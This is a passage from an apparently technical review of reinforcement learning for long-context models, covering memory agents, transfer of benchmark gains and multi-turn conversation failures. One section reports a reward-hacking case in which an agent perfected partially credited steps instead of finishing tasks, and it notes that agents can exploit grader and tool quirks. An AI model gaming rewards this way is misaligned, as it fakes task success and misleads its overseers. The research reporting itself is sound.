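In *When to Memorize and When to Stop*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward the model for changing its notes only when a chunk contains evidence, and penalize it for stopping too early or too late. This requires training data that marks where the evidence is. Using MemAgent's data, they raised a 3B model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 63.9% to 69.0% when it read to the end. With early stopping, a 7B model's accuracy barely changed, from 76.1% to 76.4%, but it took less than half the time.

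Han and colleagues measure how much the final notes increase the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and add this measure as a bonus to the reward of successful rollouts. They compare training with and without the bonus using the same model, data and number of updates, which isolates the effect of the reward better than most comparisons do. The bonus raised scores on CorpusQA from 16.4 to 19.5 and on LongMemEval from 10.0 to 12.8, but scores on MRCR stayed below 0.3. The model has only 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 512 questions, so the gains may not hold for larger models. The bonus also covers only the final notes, and all the steps of a rollout still share the resulting advantage.

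Other recipes assign credit to separate steps. *Fine-Mem* (2026) describes rewards based on five factual questions about each chunk. These rewards could encourage a model to record Norvik's revenue before it is clear why the figure matters, but also to record many facts it will never need. The reward in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) traces evidence back to the notes that recorded it and penalizes memory growth.

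### Reading the text again

*MemReread* (Ji, Weng and colleagues, 2026) achieves the largest gain over MemAgent by combining new rewards with a change in how the agent reads. It lets the model check its final notes for gaps, write a narrower question and read the whole text again. In the filings example, the model could ask for Norvik's 2023 revenue. On the second pass, the $40 million in chunk 1 would be obviously relevant.

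MemReread allows up to three rereadings, and its rewards discourage unnecessary ones. If a group has two correct rollouts and the rest fail, a correct rollout that reread once gets an answer-based advantage of 0.73, while one that reread twice gets 0.27. When every rollout fails, the method favors those that reread more, so the group can still produce an update.

Ji and colleagues trained on HotpotQA questions and tested on 2WikiMultiHopQA. All the memory agents below use Qwen3-4B and read chunks of 5,000 tokens.

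| Model | 8K tokens | 128K | 1M | Average of eight lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 68.0 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| ReMemR1 | 64.1 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 46.3 |
| MemReread | 70.3 | 54.7 | 45.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.7 | 53.1 | 25.8 | 56.8 |

MemReread beat MemAgent at all eight lengths, by 13.8 points on average. At a million tokens, it also beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, by 19.5 points. But MemReread can read the text four times while MemAgent reads it once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better training. In a separate test, adding rereading to MemAgent and ReMemR1 improved both, which suggests the extra passes account for a good part of the gain. A faster version that rereads only the chunks with the best keyword matches averaged 53.1%, 8.5 points more than MemAgent.

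## Whether the gains transfer beyond the training tasks

MemReread's test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions, but both datasets consist of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles. So a good result on the test questions doesn't show that the model would also get better at putting the events of a novel in order or at searching the web.

Transfer can mean four different things. For a model that trained on questions about company filings of up to 20,000 tokens, the tests might be:

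| Kind of transfer | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| New examples of a familiar format | The same kind of question about other companies' filings |
| Longer inputs | The same kind of question about 200,000 tokens of filings |
| Unfamiliar formats | Putting the events of a long novel in order |
| Different activities | Searching the web for an answer, or solving a short mathematics problem |

Reinforcement learning on almost any set of problems can teach a model to reason for longer, or to finish before it runs out of tokens. To attribute a gain to the long inputs, researchers therefore need a control model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on short tasks.

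### New examples of a familiar format

Wang and colleagues tested LoongRL on five datasets, three of which also supplied its training questions. The 7B model gained an average of 28.6 points on those three and 15.8 on the other two, NarrativeQA and Qasper. The smaller gain is the better guide to how the model would handle new material, though these two datasets also ask for short answers about a supplied text, as the training questions do.

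The largest gain in *QwenLong-L1.5*, from 51.27 to 82.99 on MRCR, has a similar explanation. MRCR's texts are simulated conversations, and the training data includes needle tests set in dialogues. The second-largest gain was on CorpusQA, which shares a pipeline with some of the training questions. Without these two benchmarks, the model's average gain falls from 9.9 points to 4.5.

Including MRCR also makes QwenLong-L1.5 compare better with commercial models. GPT-5 led it by 2.9 points across all six benchmarks, but by 4.5 points without MRCR. This comparison and LoongRL's with o3-mini are now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI has released much stronger models.

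Results from Lv and colleagues suggest that skill at MRCR is fairly separate from other long-context skills. Their 4B model hardly improved on MRCR until they added examples aimed at that weakness. They also tested Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model of the same size without their training. It scored 96.1 on MRCR, compared with 67.5 for their trained model, but the two scored almost the same on LongBench v2, at 45.9 and 45.5.

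### Longer inputs

LoongRL's long training inputs have roughly 16,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues tested the models on RULER at up to 128,000:

| Model | 4K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before training | 95.2 | 92.3 | 89.5 | 81.8 | 69.4 |
| 7B after training | 95.1 | 93.4 | 91.4 | 86.2 | 76.8 |
| 14B before training | 96.3 | 93.4 | 92.5 | 82.3 | 73.6 |
| 14B after training | 97.6 | 95.4 | 95.1 | 87.1 | 79.9 |

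The gains carried over to inputs eight times as long as those in training, and grew with length. But performance still fell as inputs got longer. The 7B model lost 16.5 points between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens after training, compared with 22.9 before. The gains were larger at 128,000 tokens partly because there was more room for improvement. For the 14B model, training removed a smaller share of the errors at 128,000 tokens (about 24%) than at 16,000 (about 30%).

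Part of the gain may come from how Wang and colleagues ran the test. They prompted the untrained models to complete a sentence with the answer, which is the standard RULER format, but let the trained models reason for up to 8,192 tokens before answering. The training mix also included retrieval exercises modeled on RULER, so the test measures transfer to longer inputs in a format the models had been trained on.

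NarrativeQA avoids the second problem because it wasn't in the training data. The 7B model gained 14.1 points on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, 12.2 on inputs of 16,000 to 32,000, and 14.8 on inputs of 32,000 to 64,000. The 14B model gained 13.8, 14.5 and 16.0 points over the same ranges. On this dataset, at least, the benefit didn't shrink on inputs up to four times the training length.

LongBench v2 sorts its questions into three groups by length. In the short group, the 7B model's score fell from 42.8 to 40.6 and the 14B model's rose from 43.3 to 44.4. In the medium and long groups, both models gained between 7 and 11 points. This pattern would fit models that had learned to handle length more than to reason better. The groups average about 170 questions, though, so the small changes in the short group could be chance.

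Xu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They trained on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, then tested their 4B model on LongBench v2 with a limit of 230,000 tokens. The gain was 8.6 points on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, 6.9 on 64,000 to 256,000, 4.6 on 256,000 to 512,000 and 2.1 on anything longer. They conclude that the model learned a skill that works at any length, but that doesn't fit well with a gain that shrinks by three-quarters. Inputs in the two longest groups also exceed the 230,000-token limit, so the model can have seen only part of each one.

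The decline is steeper in the results of Lv and colleagues, who trained with a context length of 160,000 tokens. These are their MRCR scores with plain GRPO:

| Model | Up to 128K | 128K–512K | 512K–1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B before training | 38.4 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| 4B after training | 67.5 | 23.4 | 4.9 |
| 30B before training | 41.6 | 24.9 | 3.7 |
| 30B after training | 81.6 | 37.5 | 9.1 |

The 30B model gained 40 points on inputs within its training length, but only about 5 on the longest inputs, where it still fails almost completely. On CorpusQA at a million tokens, its score rose from 6.4 to 9.1, while the 4B model's fell from 5.8 to 5.5. Scores on the longest MRCR inputs more than doubled but remain too low for practical use, although Lv and colleagues describe the skill as generalizing effectively to longer sequences.

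A difference in settings can also look like transfer. In Wang and colleagues' RULER results, QwenLong-L1 scored 70.2 at 128,000 tokens, while its starting model scored 40.9. But at 64,000 tokens and above, they ran QwenLong-L1 with YaRN, which adjusts how a model encodes positions to handle longer inputs. They don't list YaRN for the starting model. At 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, where neither model used YaRN, QwenLong-L1 scored two to three points lower than its starting model.

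*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that gains transfer to longer inputs. A harness is a program around a model that can keep much of a task's text outside the context window and pass the model smaller pieces. In six environments, the researchers trained a plain model and several harnesses on short tasks, then tested them on longer versions. The plain model often earned higher rewards in training but struggled on the longer versions, and the harnesses often did better there. With a harness, each step of a long task looks much like a step of a short one. This may also be why MemAgent could train on about a dozen chunks and then read hundreds.

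### Unfamiliar task formats

The most direct test of transfer between formats is by Xu and colleagues, who trained a 4B model on only one kind of task in each run. The table shows how its scores changed after 50 updates.

| Training tasks | DocFinQA | LongReason | LongBench v2 | AA-LCR | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | +8.9 | +4.6 | +4.2 | −3.0 | −2.8 |
| Combining evidence | +9.1 | +4.2 | +2.2 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
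| Reasoning | +8.3 | +5.6 | +4.1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

The retrieval tasks involve no calculation beyond counting, but training on them raised the score on LongReason's scattered reasoning problems by 4.6 points, only a point less than training on similar problems did. This looks like transfer between formats.

The DocFinQA result is harder to interpret. All three kinds of training raised the score by eight or nine points, even though retrieval practice seems unlikely to improve financial calculations. Training on QwenLong-L1's questions had about the same effect. Perhaps any of this training was enough to fix a simple problem, such as answers in the wrong form or reasoning that ran out of tokens. The 8B model, which comes from an earlier Qwen3 release, gained only 0.8 points from the full mixture, far less than the 4B and 30B models, so the problem may be specific to the release those two models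 share.

Training on retrieval alone lowered the scores on AA-LCR and GraphWalks, both of which require several pieces of evidence, but the losses are small enough to be due to chance. All three models improved on AA-LCR when trained on the full mixture, and this remains the best evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar format.

LoongRL's results on LongBench v2 are uneven in a different way. Its training data contains no dialogues, but its 7B and 14B models both rose from 35.9 to 59.0 on questions about long dialogues. On questions about several documents, which resemble the training questions, the 7B model fell from 23.2 to 21.6 and the 14B model rose from 33.6 to 37.6. The dialogue group has only 39 questions, so each model gained nine correct answers. That is a large change for such a small group, but it needs confirmation on a bigger test.

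### Mathematics and other short tasks

Long-context training could harm a model's performance on tasks with short inputs, because the model uses the same weights for both. It could also help, because a model solving a hard mathematics problem writes a long chain of reasoning and has to keep track of earlier results. The Tongyi Lab team suggests that this is why *QwenLong-L1.5* improved on the 2025 AIME.

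Lv and colleagues later tested the same model along with their own 30B model. All changes below are relative to the same untrained Qwen3 model. The agent memory tests come from BFCL-V4, a tool-use benchmark in which the model saves facts with a tool and must recall them later.

| Test | QwenLong-L1.5, tested by its makers | QwenLong-L1.5, tested by Lv and colleagues | GoLongRL, tested by its makers |
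|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | −0.31 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | +3.65 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +0.90 | +2.5 | +2.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | +0.30 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Agent memory, key-value store | +5.80 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Agent memory, similarity search | +0.64 | +2.6 | +3.2 |
| Agent memory, running summary | −1.94 | +5.1 | +4.5 |

The AIME has 30 problems a year, each worth 3.3 points, so the 3.65-point gain is about one more problem solved. The loss on the 2024 problems offsets a little of that gain. Training also included numerical calculations, which could explain a small improvement in mathematics even if the long inputs contributed nothing.

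The memory results are even less certain. The Tongyi Lab team highlights a gain of 5.8 points on the key-value store, but that gain shrank to 0.6 in the second test. The running summary showed a loss in the first test and the largest gain in the second. Much of this change comes from different baselines, since the untrained model scored 11.0 on the key-value store in one lab and 15.5 in the other.

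The training at least shows no sign of harming general performance. Lv and colleagues report gains of 0.6 to 2.3 points for both their 4B and 30B models on all four mathematics, science and general knowledge tests. No single gain is large enough to be convincing, but the gains are consistent across tests and models.

LoongRL is a weaker test of transfer to mathematics, because half of the short mathematics problems in its training mix come from the MATH dataset, which Wang and colleagues also used for testing. The 7B model's score rose from 76.0 to 78.0 and the 14B model's fell from 83.4 to 83.2, but we can't tell from these results how training on long inputs alone would have changed the scores.

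Both models got slightly worse at following instructions, such as keeping to a required format. On IFEval, the 7B model fell from 71.2 to 70.9 and the 14B model from 81.0 to 78.4. These losses are small compared with those of the Qwen models that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which scored 54.7 and 72.6 at the same sizes.

### Agent work

An agent searches the web, edits code or uses other tools over many steps, and each step adds text to its context. In principle, a model that is better at finding evidence in long inputs should therefore make a better agent. Xu and colleagues tested this by training AgentCPM-Explore, a 4B search agent, on their long-context mixture. They evaluated it on GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants, and BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online. They counted a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

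| Updates | GAIA | BrowseComp | Average of seven long-context benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1 | 27.0 | 45.6 |
| 25 | 67.7 | 29.0 | 52.9 |
| 50 | 70.9 | 34.0 | 54.6 |

The scores are consistent with tests of 127 and 100 questions. If so, the gains of 4.8 and 7.0 points mean that the model solved six and seven more questions, and each score has a standard error of four to five points. Both scores rose at both checkpoints, which is encouraging, but neither gain is clearly larger than chance could explain. Xu and colleagues call the study preliminary because it covers one agent and two benchmarks.

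The training may also have restored a skill the agent had lost. AgentCPM-Explore is based on the 4B Qwen3 model that Xu and colleagues used elsewhere, which scored 53.4 on the same seven long-context benchmarks. Turning that model into an agent seems to have lowered its score by almost eight points. Long-context training raised it to 54.6, only 1.2 points above the original model, so an agent that hadn't lost the skill might gain less.

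Xu and colleagues didn't train a second copy of the agent for another 50 updates on search tasks or short problems for comparison. For a rough sense of scale, *LiteResearcher* (2026) notes that AgentCPM-Explore's own reinforcement learning on search tasks had added only 3.8 points on GAIA. The agent's developers blamed the small gain partly on the unstable live internet. LiteResearcher's 4B agent trained in a stable local environment and reached 71.3% on GAIA, so direct practice at searching can also work well. The paper still identifies using long contexts as a key limitation of small agents.

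*Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) combines the two kinds of training. It turns a research agent's records of searching and reading into long-context training data without extra labels, and reports improvements in both long-context understanding and research tasks. Because the training data comes from research work, the method does more to make the two activities alike than to test transfer.

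### From code to documents

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, tested transfer in the opposite direction, from coding agents to documents. Their method, ContextRL, gives the model a software problem, a correct patch and two records of an agent's work, and the model has to pick the record that supports the patch. Both records come from the same repository and concern the same function.

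If Δ is the model's score for the right record minus its score for the wrong one, the added loss is

−log σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

The loss is 0.31 when the difference is 1 in favor of the right record, and 1.31 when it is 1 in favor of the wrong one. The method limits Δ to a fixed range so that a few extreme cases can't dominate, and adds this loss to GRPO's objective with a small weight, 0.005 in the best setting.

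The team trained each model on 7,000 ordinary coding tasks and 1,000 such pairs. The control used plain GRPO on 8,000 coding tasks, so it received the same amount of data.

| Starting model | Test | Before training | Plain GRPO | ContextRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LongBench v2 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 33.2 |
| | Needle test | 98.8 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| | SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
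| Klear-AgentForge-8B | LongBench v2 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 29.6 |
| | Needle test | 68.3 | 65.5 | 71.3 |
| | SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 26.6 | 28.0 | 30.2 |

Plain GRPO on coding tasks hardly changed the LongBench v2 scores and slightly lowered the needle scores. ContextRL raised all of them. Its leads of 1.4 and 2.6 points over plain GRPO on LongBench v2 are within the margin of error, but consistent gains across two models and several tests make some transfer plausible.

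How the model uses the pairs also seems to matter. When Xu, Li and colleagues turned the same pairs into ordinary training examples, reinforcement learning on them added almost nothing, and imitation reduced the share of coding problems solved to as little as zero. To choose between two near-identical records, the model has to find the detail that decides the answer, as it does when answering a question about a footnote in a long filing.

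### When the test resembles the training too closely

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues warned in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (August 2026) that an agent can earn rewards by exploiting regularities in its training environment, such as quirks of the tools, the way the grader reads a file, or the template behind the tasks. Researchers usually hold back some tasks for testing, but these share the same regularities, so they can't expose the problem.

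This happened in their own project, where an early version of the reward gave credit for partial sequences of steps and the agent learned to perfect these instead of finishing the task. The team then switched to a single reward for the complete attempt.

After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on 363 office and research tasks, a model solved 11 of 40 held-back tasks (27.5%), up from 4 (10.0%). Its gains on five outside benchmarks were smaller, between 2.8 and 9.6 points. The largest was on Toolathlon, which had inspired the training tasks and shares some of their tools. The model also improved by 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, although the training contained no such tasks. It ran a formal test of its code in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, so it may have learned a general habit of checking its work.

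Mehta and colleagues trained only one model, and imitation of a stronger model may account for some of the improvement. The reward also guaranteed poor attempts a minimum score for using several tools and finishing normally. Training on the same 363 tasks a second and third time made the model worse, which the team takes as a sign of overfitting.

The warning applies to documents too. QwenLong-L1.5 could do well on CorpusQA partly by learning how the shared pipeline words its questions.

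### The missing control

None of the projects that trained on long documents compared this with the same amount of reinforcement learning on short tasks. Wang and colleagues trained their model without KeyChain on inputs that were also around 16,000 tokens long, and the two older datasets that Xu and colleagues used for comparison also consist mostly of long inputs. These experiments show which long tasks work best, but not how much the length itself contributes.

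The evidence on short tasks is mixed. A 14B Qwen model that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 was much better than LoongRL's starting model at questions about documents, but worse on RULER, scoring 82.0 against 92.5 at 32,000 tokens. Practice in reasoning may therefore account for part of the gain on document questions while weakening retrieval. In the ContextRL study, plain GRPO on coding tasks left document scores almost unchanged, but it also improved coding by less than two points, so the training may have been too weak to change much.

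A good control would be easy to build from LoongRL's multi-hop questions. Wang and colleagues could train one model on the original short sets of documents and another on the padded versions, with the same questions, checker and number of updates. If both models improved equally at 128,000 tokens, the padding would be unnecessary and training could take far less compute. LongMath would allow the same experiment with mathematics, since each of its scattered problems began as a short one.

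## Long conversations: remembering versus getting lost

In a long conversation, a chat assistant can overlook a detail the user gave weeks earlier, or get lost because the user described a task over several messages. Training on long inputs reduces the first failure. The second also involves the model's own earlier replies, which become part of the input.

### Recalling facts from a finished conversation

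LongMemEval tests recall by asking one question about each chat history. Training raised QwenLong-L1.5's score from 60.8 to 76.4, and Lv and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points for GoLongRL. Both training sets included questions about past dialogues, so part of each gain probably comes from practice with the format. The question also comes after the chat has ended, so the transcript is much like any other long document.

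Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *StateTree*, built their long-input training around dialogue. They started from LoCoMo, a set of ten long dialogues between pairs of speakers, and trained on 616 of its 1,540 questions. As in KeyChain, the model follows random identifiers through the text to find a hidden question. But here each identifier appears in two sessions with different dates, and only the later record counts. Here is a small invented example:

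| Session | Inserted records |
|---|---|
| March 3 | 4A91 → 77C0; B25E → "Which instrument does Mara play?" |
| April 20 | B25E → "Where did Ivo go on holiday?"; 77C0 → "What is Ivo's sister called?" |
| June 11 | 4A91 → B25E; 77C0 → "When did Mara change jobs?" |

The model starts at 4A91 and follows the latest record at each step. The June record there overrides the March one, so the model goes to B25E. At B25E the April record is the later one, and it leads to the question the model has to answer, which is about Ivo's holiday. By the same rule, if a user mentions living in Leeds in March and in York in June, the model should use York.

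Training moves from trees with four questions to trees with eight. In the last stage, the records hold only fragments of a question (the person, the activity and what to ask about it), and the model has to assemble them. Training inputs are about 10,000 tokens long.

| Model | LoCoMo, 10K tokens | PersonaMem, 128K | LongMemEval, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 → 49.6 | 40.5 → 47.3 | 23.8 → 47.4 |
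| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.1 → 60.9 | 45.4 → 52.6 | 45.2 → 59.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.6 → 52.1 | 45.4 → 50.3 | 49.2 → 58.7 |

The LoCoMo gains are the least informative. The training, validation and test sets contain exactly 40%, 10% and 50% of the questions, which suggests that the team split the data by question and the model trained on the same dialogues it was tested on. PersonaMem, which covers users' changing preferences, and LongMemEval use other dialogues and much longer inputs, so those gains are better evidence. But the 7B model's 23.6-point gain on LongMemEval partly reflects its low starting score. SEALONG, an earlier method that trains a model on the best of its own responses, brought the same model's score to 45.4.

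To test whether comparing dates matters, Xu, Cui and colleagues gave the competing records unrelated identifiers, so the model couldn't tell which ones to compare. The 7B model then scored only 25.2 on LongMemEval, but this may only mean that a model learns little from a task it can't solve. Putting all the records in one session lowered the score less, to 42.8. Neither comparison shows how the model would have scored after the same 300 updates on plain dialogue questions, which it trained on for only 40 updates.

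The choice of answer checker also mattered. QwenLong-L1's combination of exact match and a small judge scored 47.4 here, compared with 42.4 for LoongRL's two-way match, which was the best of four checkers in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

### Splitting one instruction over several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied the second failure. They cut complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one piece per message. One of their problems concerns a boy named Jay, who is making snowballs:

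| Message | New information | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight | None possible |
| 2 | The fight is with his sister | None possible |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | None possible |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 3 hours |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

Eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 60 / 12 = 5 hours. A model that has already answered "3 hours" might adjust that answer instead of starting again. It could reason that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and take another 1.2 hours to replace, and so answer 4.2 hours. That ignores the snowballs that melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

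The experiment covered 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six kinds of task with 90 to 120 instructions each. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. As controls, the models also received the original instruction and, separately, all the pieces as a list in one message. Each model attempted each version ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. The version that Laban and colleagues published in 2026 gives these scores for GPT-4.1:

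| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, splitting the instruction lowered performance by a relative 39%, so a score of 90 would fall to about 55. Models kept 95% of their performance when the pieces arrived together, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The scoring even favored the split conversations, because a model could answer after every message and only its best answer counted. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

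Laban and colleagues divide the loss into a drop in ability and a rise in unreliability. They measure ability by the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting instructions across turns lowered ability by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. They conclude that models can still do most of the tasks but succeed much less consistently.

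These measures exaggerate the contrast. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts still has a 90th-percentile score of 100, so it could drop from ten successes to three without any measured loss of ability.

The conversations were short, with all the tasks needing fewer than 20,000 tokens and most fitting within 8,000. In a separate test with 31 instructions, GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs grew from 19 points with one message to 49 with two. Length is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although Du and colleagues found that 7,000 tokens can be enough to hurt a small model's performance.

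### How much current models lose

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the same six tasks. The two newest commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, still lost 13.7 and 16.4 points, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original experiment, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the team graded only the last answer and limited replies to 1,000 tokens.

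Users also change their minds, which splitting an instruction doesn't capture. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) simulates three kinds of change. A user looking for a restaurant in New York might add that it must be vegan, correct the location to Brooklyn, or switch to booking a table. The conversations below contain two changes of each kind listed, and the last message always leads back to the original problem. The scores are for GPT-5.5.

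| Conversation | School mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details added | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details corrected | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Adding details, the change closest to the original experiment, lowered the mathematics score by only 3 points. Switching tasks lowered it by 11.5, and all three kinds of change together lowered it by 18.5. On search, by contrast, the score fell most when the user only added details. But the search and software scores have standard errors of about 5 points, so small differences between rows mean little.

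Some models did far worse on software repair. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero, but mostly because it used up its limit of 100 tool calls per message.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found much larger losses with the original split instructions, even after putting the pieces in a more natural order. On mathematics, GPT-5.2 scored 94.5% with complete instructions and 69.6% with split ones. Its reported average over four tasks fell from 92.7% to 48.5%, though the four scores for complete instructions average 91.1%. Many of these conversations had more pieces than Tack and colleagues' three-message ones, which may explain part of the difference. It is therefore hard to give one figure for how much current models lose.

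*ToolTurns*, a November 2026 benchmark for agents that use tools, also shows lower scores later in a dialogue. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. But the judge doesn't see the tool results from earlier requests, so the benchmark can't isolate how much depending on earlier dialogue lowers scores. None of these scores are for OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

### Answering too early

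One explanation is that models answer before they have enough information. In Laban and colleagues' coding and mathematics conversations, models scored an average of 30.9 when they gave their first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they gave it in the last fifth. In the snowball problem, a model that gives a number after the third message has to make up how many snowballs Jay wants.

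This correlation may not be causal, because some instructions may both invite early answers and be harder to solve. The team also told GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once and that the model could ask questions. Its behavior changed, but its average score rose only from 59.1 to 60.2.

### Clinging to earlier replies

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that models stick to their earlier reasoning even when new information arrives, which is why an early answer can do harm. They collected failed conversations about problems that the model usually solves when it gets all the information at once, and asked GPT-4o to identify the cause of each failure. GPT-4o traced 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies.

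A judge may be too quick to blame a wrong final answer on the wrong reply before it. The final answers also resembled the previous reply about equally often in successful and failed conversations. Sticking to an earlier reply is therefore a general tendency, which does harm when the reply is wrong or misleading.

Li, Li and colleagues tested the effect of earlier replies by replacing every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged" in 2,973 split conversations, then having the model write the last reply again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, compared with losses of 14 to 22 points from splitting the instructions, which suggests that the old replies did not cause most of the failures.

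The average change was small, but it combined large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 22.3 points on calls to other software but fell by 13.3 on Python functions, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program contain useful work. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points. On pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. Some of these reversals may be random, since the same edit didn't always produce the same result when the team repeated it.

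Replacing the replies also shortens the conversation, so the team repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In 264 conversations, the short replacements raised scores by 6.9 points and the long ones by 6.8. The benefit therefore comes almost entirely from removing what the replies say rather than from shortening the input.

The effect also appears outside simulations. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied real chat logs with four models, including GPT-5.2. In one chat, the user asked for code that plotted data with one method, and later asked for a different method. The model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting that belonged only to the first method. Without its previous reply in the input, it wrote correct code.

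Huang and colleagues often got responses of similar quality after replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. They also found that 36.4% of follow-up messages could stand alone, and they argue that split instructions simulate real chats too narrowly. The 39% loss is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

### Misreading what the user wants

Liu and colleagues argue that the model can do the task but misunderstands the request. For example, it may take a user's silence about its last answer as approval. They had a second model rewrite each conversation as one complete request, using rules it had learned from a few earlier failures. When GPT-5.2 answered from the rewritten requests, its average score rose from 48.5% to 72.6%.

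This result doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 misreads the conversation or relies too heavily on its earlier replies, because the rewritten request replaces the conversation and so removes those replies from the model's input. One of the published rules also requires the rewriter to ignore the assistant's replies when collecting facts.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training can't solve the problem alone, because the user has left out necessary information. But in this experiment the user has supplied everything by the last message, and models keep 95% of their original performance when they get the same pieces in one message. Liu and colleagues also describe the loss as a roughly constant 60% across models, but that figure appears to be the share of performance that models keep.

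Restating the request without deleting the conversation gives a better idea of how much each cause contributes. Laban and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on four tasks:

| What GPT-4o received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pieces over several messages | 59.1 |
| The same, with all earlier pieces repeated in every message | 65.3 |
| The same, with all pieces restated once at the end | 76.6 |
| All pieces in one message, with no earlier conversation | 90.9 |

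Restating all the pieces at the end recovered 17.5 points, although the model also got an extra attempt. Scattered information is unlikely to explain the remaining 14.3 points, because the final message contained every piece. The earlier conversation must have interfered in some other way, most likely through the model's own replies.

Tack and colleagues found a similar division with GPT-5.5 on database queries. Switching tasks lowered its score from 80% to 65%, and restating the current request in every message raised it to 75%. When they asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after the user had added two details, but only 82% after the user had switched tasks twice. Misreading the request therefore seems to matter most when the user changes tasks, while clinging to earlier turns can do harm even when the request is clear.

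### Whether training on long inputs would help

None of the long-context projects discussed so far reports testing its model on split instructions, so the claim that training on long inputs fixes this failure is untested. Good results on LongMemEval don't support the claim, because that benchmark measures recall.

There is some reason to expect that training on long inputs would help in long conversations. When documents for a summary arrived over eight messages, Laban and colleagues found that 20% of the citations in the last summary referred to documents from the last message and only 8% to those from the second or third. Models that retrieve better might neglect the middle messages less. StateTree's rule that later records override earlier ones is also similar to what a model must do when a user corrects a detail.

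But better recall alone may not be enough. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory tool that retrieves facts from earlier messages, and its average score rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that splitting questions also hurts answers to multi-hop questions, the main kind used in long-context training. Retrieving documents improved the answers, but every retrieval method still did worse on split questions, and good results on complete questions didn't predict good results on split ones.

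The usual training could even encourage models to answer early. Every training question is complete, so a model can always answer at once, and training doesn't reward it for waiting for more information or abandoning an answer it gave several messages ago.

A first test would be fairly simple, because Lv and colleagues have already run QwenLong-L1.5 alongside its starting model on other benchmarks, and the split instructions are public. Running both models on the original and split versions would show whether long-context training narrows the gap between scores on the two versions or only raises both.

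## Reinforcement learning on whole conversations

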